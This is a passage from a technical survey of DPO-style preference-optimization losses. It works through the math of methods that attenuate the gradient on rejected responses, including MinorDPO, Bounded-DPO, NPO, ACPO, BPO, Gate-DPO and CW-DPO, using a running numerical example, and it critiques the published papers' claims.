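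Every rejected log-ratio starts at zero, where the derivative of the max function is undefined, so the software's convention determines the rejected response's gradient at the first step. After that, MinorDPO behaves more like a method that keeps rejected responses from rising than one that suppresses them for a while and then stops. It pushes a rejected response down only while that response is above its reference probability, which can happen when raising the chosen response also raises a similar rejected one.

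The earlier pair with overlapping gradients ($\lVert g^+\rVert = 1$, $\lVert g^-\rVert = 2$, inner product 1.2) shows the result. With the gate shut, the rejected response rises by 1.2 units per step, and with the gate open it falls by 2.8. It stays level if the gate is open 30% of the time, which amounts to an average attenuation factor of 0.3. The chosen response then gains $1 - 0.3\times1.2 = 0.64$ units per step, whereas under DPO it loses 0.2. In general, whenever the two gradients overlap, holding $r^-$ level requires

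$$a = \frac{\langle g^+, g^-\rangle}{\lVert g^-\rVert^2}, \qquad \text{so the chosen response changes by}\quad \lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \frac{\langle g^+, g^-\rangle^2}{\lVert g^-\rVert^2} = \lVert g^+\rVert^2\sin^2\phi.$$

This is never negative, so MinorDPO removes the overlap problem to first order when each pair is considered separately, but it hardly suppresses the rejected response. A mistake that the model makes often will become rarer only as probability shifts from it to the chosen answer.

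Xie and colleagues give a weak argument that the floor at the reference probability is closer to the original reinforcement learning objective. At the optimum of that objective, the log-ratio of a response is $R/\beta - \log Z$. With $\beta = 0.1$, two responses whose rewards differ by 2 therefore have log-ratios that differ by 20, and nothing keeps the worse one near its reference probability. The objective's penalty for leaving the reference model is also averaged over the trained model's own outputs, so a response that the trained model almost never gives adds almost nothing to the penalty.

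The empirical case is better, though narrow. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B-Chat for one epoch on pairs of closely similar mathematical solutions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. DPO did worst in every setting, and MinorDPO had the top score at both learning rates. At the higher rate with $\beta$ of 0.02 or 0.04, DPO's output was too repetitive to score. But they used only this dataset, and DPO is most likely to fail on near-identical pairs like these. They also warn that MinorDPO may underfit some data, and suggest raising the learning rate if it does.

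### Bounded-DPO

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, make the cut-off gradual. Their complaint is that the DPO loss reaches its lowest value whenever the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. *Bounded-DPO* (BDPO) replaces the rejected probability with a mixture of the trained model and the reference model,

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-\mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x), \qquad 0<\lambda<1,$$

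and otherwise leaves the DPO loss as it was. Since the reference model is frozen, the mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Dividing the mixture by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ puts the loss in terms of log-ratios:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[r^+ - \log(\lambda e^{r^-} + 1 - \lambda)\big]\Big).$$

The gradient of the inner logarithm is $g^-$ multiplied by

$$a = \frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)} = \sigma\Big(r^- + \log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\Big).$$

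BDPO is therefore DPO with a smooth gate on $r^-$. Cho and colleagues emphasise that the derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability stays finite where DPO's goes to infinity. As with Yan and colleagues, that infinity comes from differentiating with respect to probability rather than log-probability, but BDPO's gate still shrinks the rejected response's gradient when the derivative is taken with respect to log-probability.

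At the default $\lambda = 0.5$ the gate is $\sigma(r^-)$. It starts at 0.5, so the rejected response receives half of the usual relative push from the first step. The gate is 0.27 after $r^-$ falls by 1 log unit, 0.12 after 2, and 0.007 after 5. In the running example the gate is about $2\times10^{-9}$. The mixture term has reached its floor of $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so the effective margin is $-5 + 0.69 = -4.31$ and the chosen gradient has weight $0.1\,\sigma(0.431) = 0.0606$. The rejected weight is about $10^{-10}$, so the result is practically the same as with MinorDPO.

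A fall of 5 log units is large for a one-word answer, but spread evenly over a rejected answer of 200 tokens it is only 0.025 per token, which lowers each token's probability by about 2.5%. The same total fall can also come from a single token becoming about 150 times less likely. If that token is the sign error that made the answer wrong, the gate closes at the right moment, because the model no longer makes the mistake, but if it belongs to a stock opening phrase, the gate closes before the error has been corrected.

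Changing $\lambda$ does little about this. The gate falls to one half at $r^- = \log((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, which is −2.2 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and −4.6 for $\lambda = 0.99$. Keeping half of the push at $r^- = -20$ would require $\lambda$ to be within about two billionths of 1. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\lambda = 0$ gives training on the chosen response alone. For long answers, almost all values in between give something close to $\lambda = 0$.

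#### What the theorems guarantee

Cho and colleagues prove two theorems for a dataset that contains a single pair. One concerns the optimum. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x) > 0$, the policy that minimises the BDPO loss has

$$\pi^*(y^+\mid x) = 1, \qquad \pi^*(y^-\mid x) = 0.$$

The BDPO loss falls as $\pi_\theta(y^+)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^-)$ rises. Because the denominator is bounded below, the ratio is largest when the chosen response has a probability of 1. This policy also minimises the DPO loss, but so does a model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one a probability of zero, which is not optimal for BDPO.

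The theorem describes an odd goal for training. Cho and colleagues name closeness to the reference model as one of DPO's two purposes, but a model that answers a prompt only with one memorised response has moved about as far from the reference as it can. Any closeness must therefore come from stopping before the optimum. In practice, BDPO did keep the model fairly close. After 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had an estimated divergence from the reference of 177 under BDPO and 372 under DPO.

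The other theorem is more useful. If training starts at the reference model and every step lowers the loss, then at every step

$$\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x).$$

The quantity in square brackets in the BDPO loss starts at zero and can only rise, so in log-ratios $r^+ \ge \log(\lambda e^{r^-} + 1 - \lambda) \ge \log(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen response cannot lose more than half of its probability. The same reasoning gives $r^+ \ge 0$ for MinorDPO. Under these assumptions, neither method could reach the running example, in which $r^+ = -5$. The weights of 0.0606 and 0.0622 describe how strongly the two losses would pull a model back from a state that DPO had produced.

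Real training has many pairs, and a step that lowers the average loss may raise the loss on some of them. Cho and colleagues leave the extension to several pairs for future work, but part of it follows from convexity. The function $-\log\sigma(\beta u)$ is convex and decreasing in $u$, so whenever the average training loss is no higher than at the start, the average of $u$ is at least zero. The *average* chosen log-ratio then stays at or above $\log(1-\lambda)$ for BDPO and at or above zero for MinorDPO. DPO has no comparable guarantee, because its $u$ is the margin. Individual chosen responses can still fall, and the guarantee does not extend to prompts outside the training set. In Cho and colleagues' runs, the chosen log-probabilities rose.

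The guarantee is strong because suppressing a rejected response barely lowers the loss. Driving its probability to zero adds at most 0.69 to the effective margin. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $r^+ = 0$, that lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.659. Any further reduction has to come from raising the probability of the chosen response.

### The same shape in machine unlearning

Researchers who try to make a model forget particular text had already met the danger of pushing without limit. The simple method, gradient ascent, lowers the log-probability of the unwanted text with a constant weight. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that the model's general usefulness soon collapses under this treatment and its output turns to gibberish. They delete the chosen term from the DPO loss and keep the rest, up to a constant:

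$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta r^-), \qquad \nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = W g^-, \qquad W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta} = 2\,\sigma(\beta r^-).$$

The weight $W$ starts at 1 and decreases as the text becomes less probable. Like BDPO's gate, it is a logistic function of $r^-$, but $r^-$ is multiplied by $\beta$, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the decrease is spread over a range of $r^-$ ten times wider. At $r^- = -20$, $W$ is still 0.24.

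Suppose $r^-$ falls at a rate proportional to its weight. Under gradient ascent the rate is constant, so $r^-$ falls linearly with time. Under Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), $W$ is roughly $2e^{\beta r^-}$ once $r^-$ is well below zero, so $r^-$ falls only logarithmically with time. Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for logistic regression with nearly orthogonal inputs, where the parameters move away from their starting point linearly in the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

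NPO was tested on TOFU, a benchmark in which Llama-2-7B-chat first learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. A model passes if it is statistically hard to distinguish from one that never saw the forgotten authors. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with a supervised loss on the remaining authors passed while keeping most of the model's general ability.

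This is good evidence that a push that never fades is harmful, but weaker evidence for attenuating DPO, whose push already fades. The NPO weight is DPO's weight $c$ with $r^+$ fixed at zero, rescaled to start at 1. In the running example, DPO retains 36% of its original push and NPO retains 24%. DPO retains more only because the chosen response has also become less likely, which has narrowed DPO's margin. The unlearning results don't show that a gate as abrupt as BDPO's is needed.

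### ACPO

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, measure distance by the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. They study models that take both images and text, where the two responses often share words that name things in the image. They argue that lowering the probability of the rejected response also makes the model less confident in those shared words, so it relies instead on what text usually says. Their method keeps the gradient from the rejected response at full strength until the margin is large enough, then weakens it.

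The required separation grows with length:

$$\tau = \delta\,(|y^+| + |y^-|),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and $\delta$ is a constant. Huang and colleagues look for the coefficient $a$ at which $\beta r^+ - a\beta r^- = \tau$, solve for it, and confine the result to the interval from 0 to 1:

$$a = \text{clamp}\left(\text{sg}\left[\frac{\beta r^+ - \tau}{\beta r^-}\right],\,0,\,1\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta r^+ - a\,\beta r^-).$$

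The symbol sg marks a stop-gradient, which means the optimiser treats the coefficient as a constant.

Take a rejected response that has fallen below its reference probability, so that $r^- < 0$. While $\beta(r^+ - r^-)$ is below $\tau$, the fraction exceeds 1, the clamp sets $a = 1$, and the loss is exactly that of DPO. Once the margin passes the target, $a$ drops below 1 by just enough to make the quantity inside the sigmoid equal to $\tau$. ACPO thus holds the effective margin at the target however far apart the two responses really are, and the gradient becomes

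$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\tau)\,(g^+ - a\,g^-).$$

The chosen gradient now has the fixed weight $\beta\sigma(-\tau)$, whereas under DPO its weight would keep shrinking. Without the stop-gradient, the loss in this range would be constant and so have no gradient. If the chosen response alone satisfies $\beta r^+ > \tau$, the coefficient on the rejected term reaches zero and only the chosen term remains.

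A constant pull on the chosen response is useful if $\sigma(-\tau)$ is not negligible. Huang and colleagues use $\delta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which gives the following values.

| Tokens in both responses | Target $\tau$ | Margin needed, in log units | Chosen weight at the target, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 54% |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 24% |
| 50 | 5 | 50 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 0.009% |
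| 400 | 40 | 400 | about $10^{-15}$% |

For responses longer than a couple of sentences, the formula starts to attenuate only after the DPO gradient has nearly vanished. In the running example, $\beta$ times the margin is 1.5, so ACPO would differ from DPO only if the two responses totalled fewer than 15 tokens. The training data of Huang and colleagues include short answers, from multiple-choice questions and text recognition, as well as longer image descriptions.

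The code and the formula may differ. Huang and colleagues explain $\delta = 0.1$ as making the model $e^{0.1}\approx 1.105$ times more confident per token, which would be right for log-ratios without $\beta$. Their definition of the reward includes $\beta$, which makes the target a full log unit per token, a factor of 2.7. If they measured the target without $\beta$, 400 tokens would require a margin of 40 log units. DPO's weight at that margin is still 3.6% of its starting value, so the gate would still have some gradient to act on. Their training curves fit this second reading better. They report an average reward margin of about 27 for DPO, and if that number included $\beta$, the weight on an average pair would have become negligible long before the margin reached that value.

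Huang and colleagues also use a different clamp in practice, keeping the coefficient between 0.3 and 0.95. Until a response reaches the target, ACPO is therefore equivalent to DPO-Shift with a factor of 0.95, rather than to DPO. They used the same factor for their DPO-Shift baseline. The published formula makes the two methods identical on long responses with $r^- < 0$, yet their curves show ACPO raising chosen rewards about twice as much as DPO-Shift.

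Part of the difference may come from the case $r^- > 0$, which their analysis excludes by assuming $r^- < 0$. When the rejected response has become more likely than under the reference model, and the chosen response has not reached the target on its own, the fraction is negative and the clamp sets the coefficient to its lower limit. ACPO then pushes least on a rejected response that is rising, which is the reverse of what MinorDPO does. Early in training, when similar responses often rise together, this could give the chosen response a long head start. At the first step the denominator is zero, so the sign of the small number that replaces it determines which of the two limits the coefficient takes.

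### BPO

In Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, the yardstick for the rejected response is the progress of the chosen one.

 Lowering a response is the easier task, Sun and colleagues argue, since any other token can absorb the lost probability, whereas raising one specific response requires the model to recognise what makes it right. DPO adds the two achievements together, so the easy one can stand in for the hard one. Balanced Preference Optimization (BPO) counts only the smaller:

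$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\min(\beta r^+,\; -\alpha\beta r^-)\big), \qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

In each step, the gradient therefore comes from only one response in a pair. If $r^+ < -\alpha r^-$, it comes from the chosen response, with weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta r^+)$. Otherwise it comes from the rejected response, with weight $\alpha\beta\sigma(\alpha\beta r^-)$. In the running example, the inequality holds by a wide margin for any $\alpha$, so the weight is 0.0622 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, as with MinorDPO.

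Over many steps the two terms stay roughly equal, which means $r^- \approx -r^+/\alpha$. So $r^-$ may keep falling, but only in proportion to the gain in $r^+$. A smaller $\alpha$ lightens the penalty on rejected responses at each step, which is how Sun and colleagues describe it, but it also lets $r^-$ fall further at the balance point. The pair with overlapping gradients confirms this. The table gives the average factor on the rejected gradient that keeps each method in balance, and the resulting changes per unit of weight on the chosen gradient.

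| Method | Average factor | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | −0.20 | −2.80 | +2.60 |
| BPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.50 | +0.40 | −0.80 | +1.20 |
| BPO, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.42 | +0.49 | −0.49 | +0.98 |
| MinorDPO | 0.30 | +0.64 | 0 | +0.64 |

BDPO also ends up in the last row. Its gate falls to 0.3 when the rejected response is 0.85 log units below its reference probability, and for this pair the response then stays at that probability.

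On mathematics problems, Sun and colleagues obtained their best results at $\alpha = 0.5$ with the logistic loss above and at 0.3 with a hinge loss, which is flat once the margin is large enough. They conclude that relaxing the constraint on rejected responses helps. Given the balance point, the results seem to be better evidence for letting the rejected response fall two or three times as far as the chosen one rises. They also prove that if the smaller term is at least $\gamma$, then $\pi_\theta(y^+) \ge e^{\gamma/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)$. This restates the definition of a minimum and does not show that training reaches a positive $\gamma$. The convexity argument is slightly stronger because it guarantees that the average chosen log-ratio does not go below zero while the average loss is no higher than at the start.

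### Change since the start and probability now

In the running example, MinorDPO, BDPO and BPO all raise the weight on the chosen response to more than three times its DPO value. Once their gates close, they do supervised training on the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as $r^+$ grows. If the likelihood of the chosen response then rises, the cause could be this larger weight as well as the weaker push on the rejected response. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping DPO's weight $c$ on the chosen gradient and applying BDPO's gate only to the rejected gradient.

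Another problem is that $r^-$ measures only how much a response's probability has changed, while the squeezing effect depends on how improbable the response is now. Before the first step, BDPO therefore applies the same factor of 0.5 to a fluent answer and a garbled one, and NPO applies the same weight of 1, although squeezing makes it riskier to lower the probability of the garbled one. *Simplicity Prevails*, a paper on unlearning, criticises NPO on these grounds. It argues that relying on the reference model divides effort poorly between easy and hard texts and produces a weight that does little to smooth the gradient early in training.

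Later in training, the opposite mismatch occurs. If the log-probability of a fluent 200-token answer falls by 5 nats, a typical token probability falls only from 0.5 to 0.488. The model still writes text like this, but BDPO has already removed more than 99% of the downward push.

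## Gating by the model's own probability of the rejected response

Gates based on $r^-$ ignore how improbable a rejected response is now, so several methods use the model's current probability of the response instead. These methods assume that lowering the probability of rejected responses is a normal part of preference learning and does harm only when the response is already improbable. Lowering it further then teaches the model almost nothing about the preference but still reduces the probability of other plausible outputs. Mouiche and Bahi call these low-probability regions "valleys" and conclude that the gradient should be attenuated only there.

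DPO's own shrinking weight $c$ only partly protects such responses. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* describes a wide "vulnerable region" where $\sigma(\beta(r^+ - r^-))$ is between 0.8 and 0.99. In this region the model has nearly solved the pair, but $c$ is still between 1% and 20% of $\beta$. The running example, at 0.82, is in this region.

### Two measures of improbability

Mouiche and Bahi proposed *Gate-DPO* in May 2026 and later revised it. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token $t$ of the rejected response, after the prompt and the preceding tokens of that response, and let $T$ be the number of tokens. The "sequence-level" version of the method uses the geometric mean,

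$$s_{\text{seq}} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\Big).$$

A value of 0.1 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Without the division by $T$, every long answer would look improbable because its probability is a product of many factors.

The "token-level" version uses the 10% quantile of the same probabilities, the value that a tenth of the tokens fall below. It can detect an improbable stretch that is hard to see in the geometric mean. If a rejected answer has 80 tokens with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.002, the geometric mean is still 0.27, while the quantile is 0.002.

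Both versions, including the token-level one, compute one number for the whole rejected response and apply the same factor to all its tokens. This is coarse, because squeezing happens at individual positions. If the gate closes because of the 20 improbable tokens, it also weakens the gradient on the 80 fluent ones, which may contain the mistake. And a single token with probability 0.0001 in an otherwise fluent 100-token response barely affects either statistic, so training keeps pushing it down at full strength.

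### From the statistic to the loss

The attenuation factor is a logistic function of the statistic:

$$a = \sigma\big(\alpha(s - \tau)\big).$$

Here $\tau$ is the probability at which the gate is half open and $\alpha$ sets how sharply it closes (neither is related to the constants with the same letters in BPO and ACPO). Mouiche and Bahi use $\alpha = 50$ throughout, with $\tau = 0.10$ for the geometric mean and $\tau = 0.005$ for the quantile. They then put the factor on the rejected log-ratio, inside the margin:

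$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(r^+ - \text{sg}[a]\,r^-)\big).$$

The method needs no extra pass through the model, since DPO already computes the token probabilities. Mouiche and Bahi report that it adds less than 5% to training time.

The stop-gradient is essential. Once $r^-$ is negative, the loss falls when $a$ rises, and $a$ rises when the rejected response becomes *more* likely. If the optimiser could differentiate through the geometric-mean gate, the factor on the rejected gradient would be

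$$a\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha(1-a)\,s\,r^-}{T}\Big)$$

instead of $a$. With $s = 0.05$ and $r^- = -20$, as in the running example, the bracket is about $1 - 46/T$. For any rejected response shorter than 46 tokens it is negative, and training would raise the probability of the rejected response in order to open the gate.

This design corrects BDPO's mismatch on long fluent answers. The earlier 200-token answer, with a typical token probability of 0.488, keeps essentially all of its push. But the design overcorrects, because in practice the gate will never close on that answer. The answer's log-probability would have to fall by about another 317 to half close the gate, and DPO's weight has already fallen to a hundredth of its starting value by the time the margin reaches 53.

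For long responses, the gate thus stays close to the value each pair starts with. If the rejected response in the running example has 200 tokens, its fall of 20 log units has lowered the geometric mean only from 0.055 to 0.050, and the gate from 0.10 to 0.08. If it has 20 tokens, the same fall has lowered the geometric mean from 0.136 to 0.050, and the gate from 0.86 to 0.08. Mouiche and Bahi's description of their method as responding to the model's changing state is therefore accurate for short responses.

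### A weaker push and a larger loss weight

Because $a$ is a constant as far as the optimiser is concerned, the gradient has the same form as that of DPO-Shift, with a factor that now varies between pairs:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate}} = -c_a\,(g^+ - a\,g^-), \qquad c_a = \beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r^+ - a\,r^-)\big).$$

The gate has two effects. It multiplies the rejected gradient by $a$, and it changes the loss weight common to both gradients. The difference between the gated margin and the ordinary one is

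$$(r^+ - a\,r^-) - (r^+ - r^-) = (1-a)\,r^-.$$

This is negative whenever $r^- < 0$, so the gated margin is smaller, which makes $c_a$ larger than DPO's weight for the same model. At the first step $r^- = 0$, so only the direct attenuation operates. If the probability of the rejected response has risen above its reference value, the sign reverses and the gate reduces the loss weight.

In the running example, $s = 0.05$, so the sequence gate is $\sigma(50\times(-0.05)) = \sigma(-2.5) = 0.076$. The effective margin drops from 15 to $-5 + 0.076\times20 = -3.5$. The weight on the chosen gradient rises from 0.0182 to $0.1\,\sigma(0.35) = 0.0586$, and the weight on the rejected gradient falls from 0.0182 to $0.076\times0.0586 = 0.0045$. The gate scales the rejected term to 7.6%, but the loss weight more than triples, so the rejected gradient keeps about a quarter of its original weight.

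Mouiche and Bahi checked the second effect by reconstructing the average loss weight on held-out pairs from their training logs. On Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, the average fell by 43.5% over the first 4,500 examples under DPO, by 24.8% with the sequence gate and by 25.6% with the token gate. Both gates slowed the decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where the average fell by 5.0% under DPO, by 6.5% with the sequence gate and by 14.3% with the token gate. A possible reason is that the weight also shrinks when the chosen response becomes more likely, which is a sign of success. A slower decline is therefore a poor measure by itself of how well training is going, though it does confirm that the gate changes how fast the loss saturates.

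When strong gating reduces $a$ to 0.076 for the pair with overlapping gradients ($\lVert g^+\rVert = 1$, $\lVert g^-\rVert = 2$, inner product 1.2), the chosen response gains 0.91 units per step and the rejected one gains 0.90, so the margin hardly grows. As the rejected response becomes more probable, the gate reopens and $a$ increases. If the gradients kept these sizes, the rejected response would settle where $a = 0.3$, at a geometric mean of 0.083. MinorDPO and BDPO hold the rejected response of such a pair near its reference probability, whereas Gate-DPO draws it towards a fixed level just below $\tau$.

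Mouiche and Bahi acknowledge this transfer from the chosen gradient and offer it as the reason rejected responses became slightly more likely in some of their LLaMA-7B runs. Those runs used the token gate, whose factor cannot fall below 0.438. In the pair considered here, the rejected response becomes more likely only when the factor is under 0.3, so their explanation can apply only to pairs with more overlap.

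### How far each gate can close

Neither statistic can be negative, so the gate has a lowest possible value:

$$a_{\min} = \sigma(-\alpha\tau).$$

The floor is about 0.7% for the sequence default, where $\alpha\tau = 5$, and 43.8% for the token default, where $\alpha\tau = 0.25$. The token gate therefore leaves nearly half of the rejected term in place, however improbable the rejected tokens become. The smallest value in Mouiche and Bahi's training logs was 0.438, which matches this floor.

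The high floor matters because the loss weight is larger. In the running example, when the token gate is at its floor, the effective margin is 3.8, the chosen weight is 0.0407 and the rejected weight is 0.0178, only 2% below the rejected weight under ordinary DPO. In this state the token gate hardly protects the improbable response, and its main effect is to more than double the pull on the chosen one.

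In Mouiche and Bahi's runs, the token gate nevertheless did about as well as the sequence gate. They attribute this to the quantile locating valleys more precisely, but a simpler explanation may be that the two gates attenuated by similar amounts overall, despite their very different floors. The logged gate values averaged about 62–68% over training for the sequence version and 58–69% for the token version. The larger chosen weight could also explain much of the benefit, as with BDPO. Applying the sequence gate to the rejected gradient alone would give weights of 0.0182 and 0.0014 in the running example.

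A floor above zero also means that the loss eventually saturates. With $r^+ = 0$ and the gate at its floor, the loss weight drops to a hundredth of DPO's starting value once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 53 under DPO, about 120 under the token version and about 7,900 under the sequence version. Training would not come close to a fall of 7,900.

### The gate without a language model

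Mouiche and Bahi also tested gating without text, following an experiment by Ren and Sutherland. The model is a multiclass logistic regression, in which a linear layer and a softmax assign probabilities to $K$ classes. Mouiche and Bahi take gradient steps that lower one class's probability and multiply each step by a gate. The five cases are raising the class's probability instead, lowering it in a flat distribution, lowering it when the class is the most probable, lowering it when the class is in a low-probability valley, and a version with 1,000 classes.

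In the valley case without a gate, nearly all the probability moved to the top class, and the distribution then barely changed, with the largest further change about $3\times10^{-6}$. With a gate of about 0.38, the distribution stayed more spread out. These results confirm that a softmax and a downward push are enough to cause squeezing. They are weaker evidence for the gate, because a smaller step does less damage however its size is set. The natural comparison would be an ungated run with a fixed learning rate 0.38 times as large. The runs also include no chosen response, so they don't show whether the smaller step would help or hinder learning from one.

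The toy gate also differs from the one in Gate-DPO, because it works on a logarithmic scale:

$$a = \sigma\big(\alpha(\log p - \log\tau)\big) = \frac{p^\alpha}{p^\alpha + \tau^\alpha}.$$

This version has no floor. With $\alpha = 50$ it is almost a switch, since a class at 90% of the threshold is scaled by a factor of 0.005. A gate of 0.38 corresponds to a class only 1% below the threshold, so either the valley class was barely in the valley or the figure is an average over steps. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of gating more than the formula that Mouiche and Bahi apply to language models.

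### Adding the gate to other losses

Any loss with a separate rejected log-ratio can use the same gate, though losses with a finite target need more care. For DPO-Shift, Mouiche and Bahi multiply $a$ by the factor $f$, which follows a schedule over training and is the same for every pair at a given step. They also derive, but do not run, gated forms of BDPO and of a DPO loss with an added supervised term.

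*Cal-DPO* is a variant of DPO that adds two squared terms, which pull the log-ratios towards fixed targets of $+1/(2\beta)$ and $-1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ these targets are +5 and −5, and the rejected term is $(r^- + 5)^2$. Mouiche and Bahi put the gate outside the square:

$$a\,(r^- + 5)^2, \qquad \text{with derivative}\quad 2a\,(r^- + 5).$$

The derivative is zero at $r^- = -5$ for every value of $a$, so the gate changes how hard the term pulls and leaves the target alone. Putting the gate inside gives

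$$(a\,r^- + 5)^2, \qquad \text{with derivative}\quad 2a\,(a\,r^- + 5),$$

and the target becomes $-5/a$. At $a = 0.076$ that is −66 log units, and at the sequence gate's floor it is about −750. The more improbable the response, the further down the loss would try to push it. In the running example, where $r^- = -20$, the derivative is −2.3 with the gate outside and +0.5 with it inside. Gradient descent on this term would raise the rejected response towards −5 in one case and lower it further in the other.

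The gated version of *IPO* (Identity Preference Optimization) has a similar problem that Mouiche and Bahi do not discuss. IPO replaces DPO's open-ended loss with a squared one that has its minimum at a margin of $1/(2\beta)$, or 5 here. The gated loss is

$$\big(r^+ - a\,r^- - 5\big)^2,$$

with $a$ inside the square. Ungated IPO would find the running example's margin of 15 too large and would bring the two responses back together. The gated margin is −3.5, below the target, so the gated loss pulls them further apart. The situation is less dangerous than in Cal-DPO's calibration term, because the chosen response can close the gap by rising, and the gate gives it most of the gradient. But if the chosen response stays at its reference probability, the target for the rejected one again moves from −5 to −66.

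### Cooling weights for image captions

Mouiche and Bahi believe that theirs is the first detached gate to use the rejected response's current probability for this purpose. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* had published something very close in October 2025, for models that take both images and text. Its method, *Cooling-Weighted DPO* (CW-DPO), puts a "cooling weight" in the same place in the margin:

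$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CW}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(r^+ - a\,r^-)\big), \qquad a = \sigma\Big(\frac{\log s_{\text{seq}} - \ell}{\kappa}\Big).$$

The defaults are $\ell = -3$ and $\kappa = 1$. With $\kappa = 1$ the weight simplifies to

$$a = \frac{s_{\text{seq}}}{s_{\text{seq}} + e^{-3}} = \frac{s_{\text{seq}}}{s_{\text{seq}} + 0.05}.$$

This is the toy gate of Mouiche and Bahi with an exponent of 1 instead of 50. It also has the same shape as BDPO's gate at $\lambda = 0.5$, $\pi_\theta/(\pi_\theta + \pi_{\text{ref}})$, but it works per token and uses a fixed level in place of the reference model. It has no floor, and because it is gradual, it attenuates fluent responses a little and improbable ones less abruptly than Gate-DPO does.

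| Geometric mean of the token probabilities | Gate-DPO (sequence) | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.076 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.17 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The running example lies almost exactly at CW-DPO's halfway point. The chosen weight is 0.0377, and the rejected weight is 0.0189, slightly more than DPO's 0.0182.

The derivation treats the cooling weight as locally constant, but the published algorithm includes no stop-gradient. If the code differentiated through the weight, the factor in the running example would change sign for rejected responses shorter than 10 tokens, about the length of a short image caption.

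Before applying this loss, CW-DPO runs a modified supervised stage that adds a penalty of $\lambda\max(0,\,C + \log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x))$, averaged over a batch. The penalty applies when the negative examples are too probable, so it does the opposite of its stated purpose, which is to keep the model from dismissing them too early. The stage may still be useful for another reason.

The paper tested the method on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and on COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, scoring the output with CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. The full method scored 142.6 and ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO scored 137.2. Several comparisons indicate where the gain comes from:

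- Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant (the paper gives 0.7 and 1.0 as examples) lowered the score only to 141.5. Accuracy on two broader tests of image understanding fell by 1.0 and 1.3 points.
- Leaving out the modified supervised stage lowered the score to 137.6.
- Training on extremely improbable negatives, which the full method filters out, lowered it to 137.4.

The filter's effect is good evidence that such negatives do damage. It is also puzzling, because the cooling weight should already have made them harmless. A negative with an average log-probability of −6 gets a weight of 0.05. In these tests, discarding improbable negatives had a far larger effect than attenuating them smoothly.

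Another comparison replaced the rejected captions, which GPT-4 had written by slightly altering good ones, with captions from the model's own beam search. CW-DPO's lead over DPO barely changed, from 5.4 points to 5.3. The paper presents this as proof that the cooling mechanism works when many negatives are easy. But beam search tries to find the outputs to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the cooling weights on these captions should start close to 1 and attenuate the gradient very little. Unless training quickly made the captions improbable, most of the lead must come from something other than cooling.

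The weight behaves as intended on the few examples the paper tracks. The researchers wrote easy, medium and hard wrong captions by hand for three images. During training, the weight fell first for the easy captions, then the medium ones, and stayed high longest for the hard ones.

### Comparing the rejected response with the chosen one

*AdaDPO*, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs no fixed threshold, because it compares the two responses with each other. It leaves the coefficient on the rejected log-ratio at $\beta$ and rescales the one on the chosen log-ratio:

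$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Ada}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho\,r^+ - \beta\,r^-\big), \qquad \rho = \text{sg}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}\right].$$

The stop-gradient again makes the coefficient a constant. The loss's derivatives with respect to the two probabilities are then equal in size, which is the balance Chen and colleagues want. AdaDPO scales the rejected gradient by $1/\rho$ relative to the chosen one, so it attenuates the rejected gradient in this relative sense when the chosen response is more probable.

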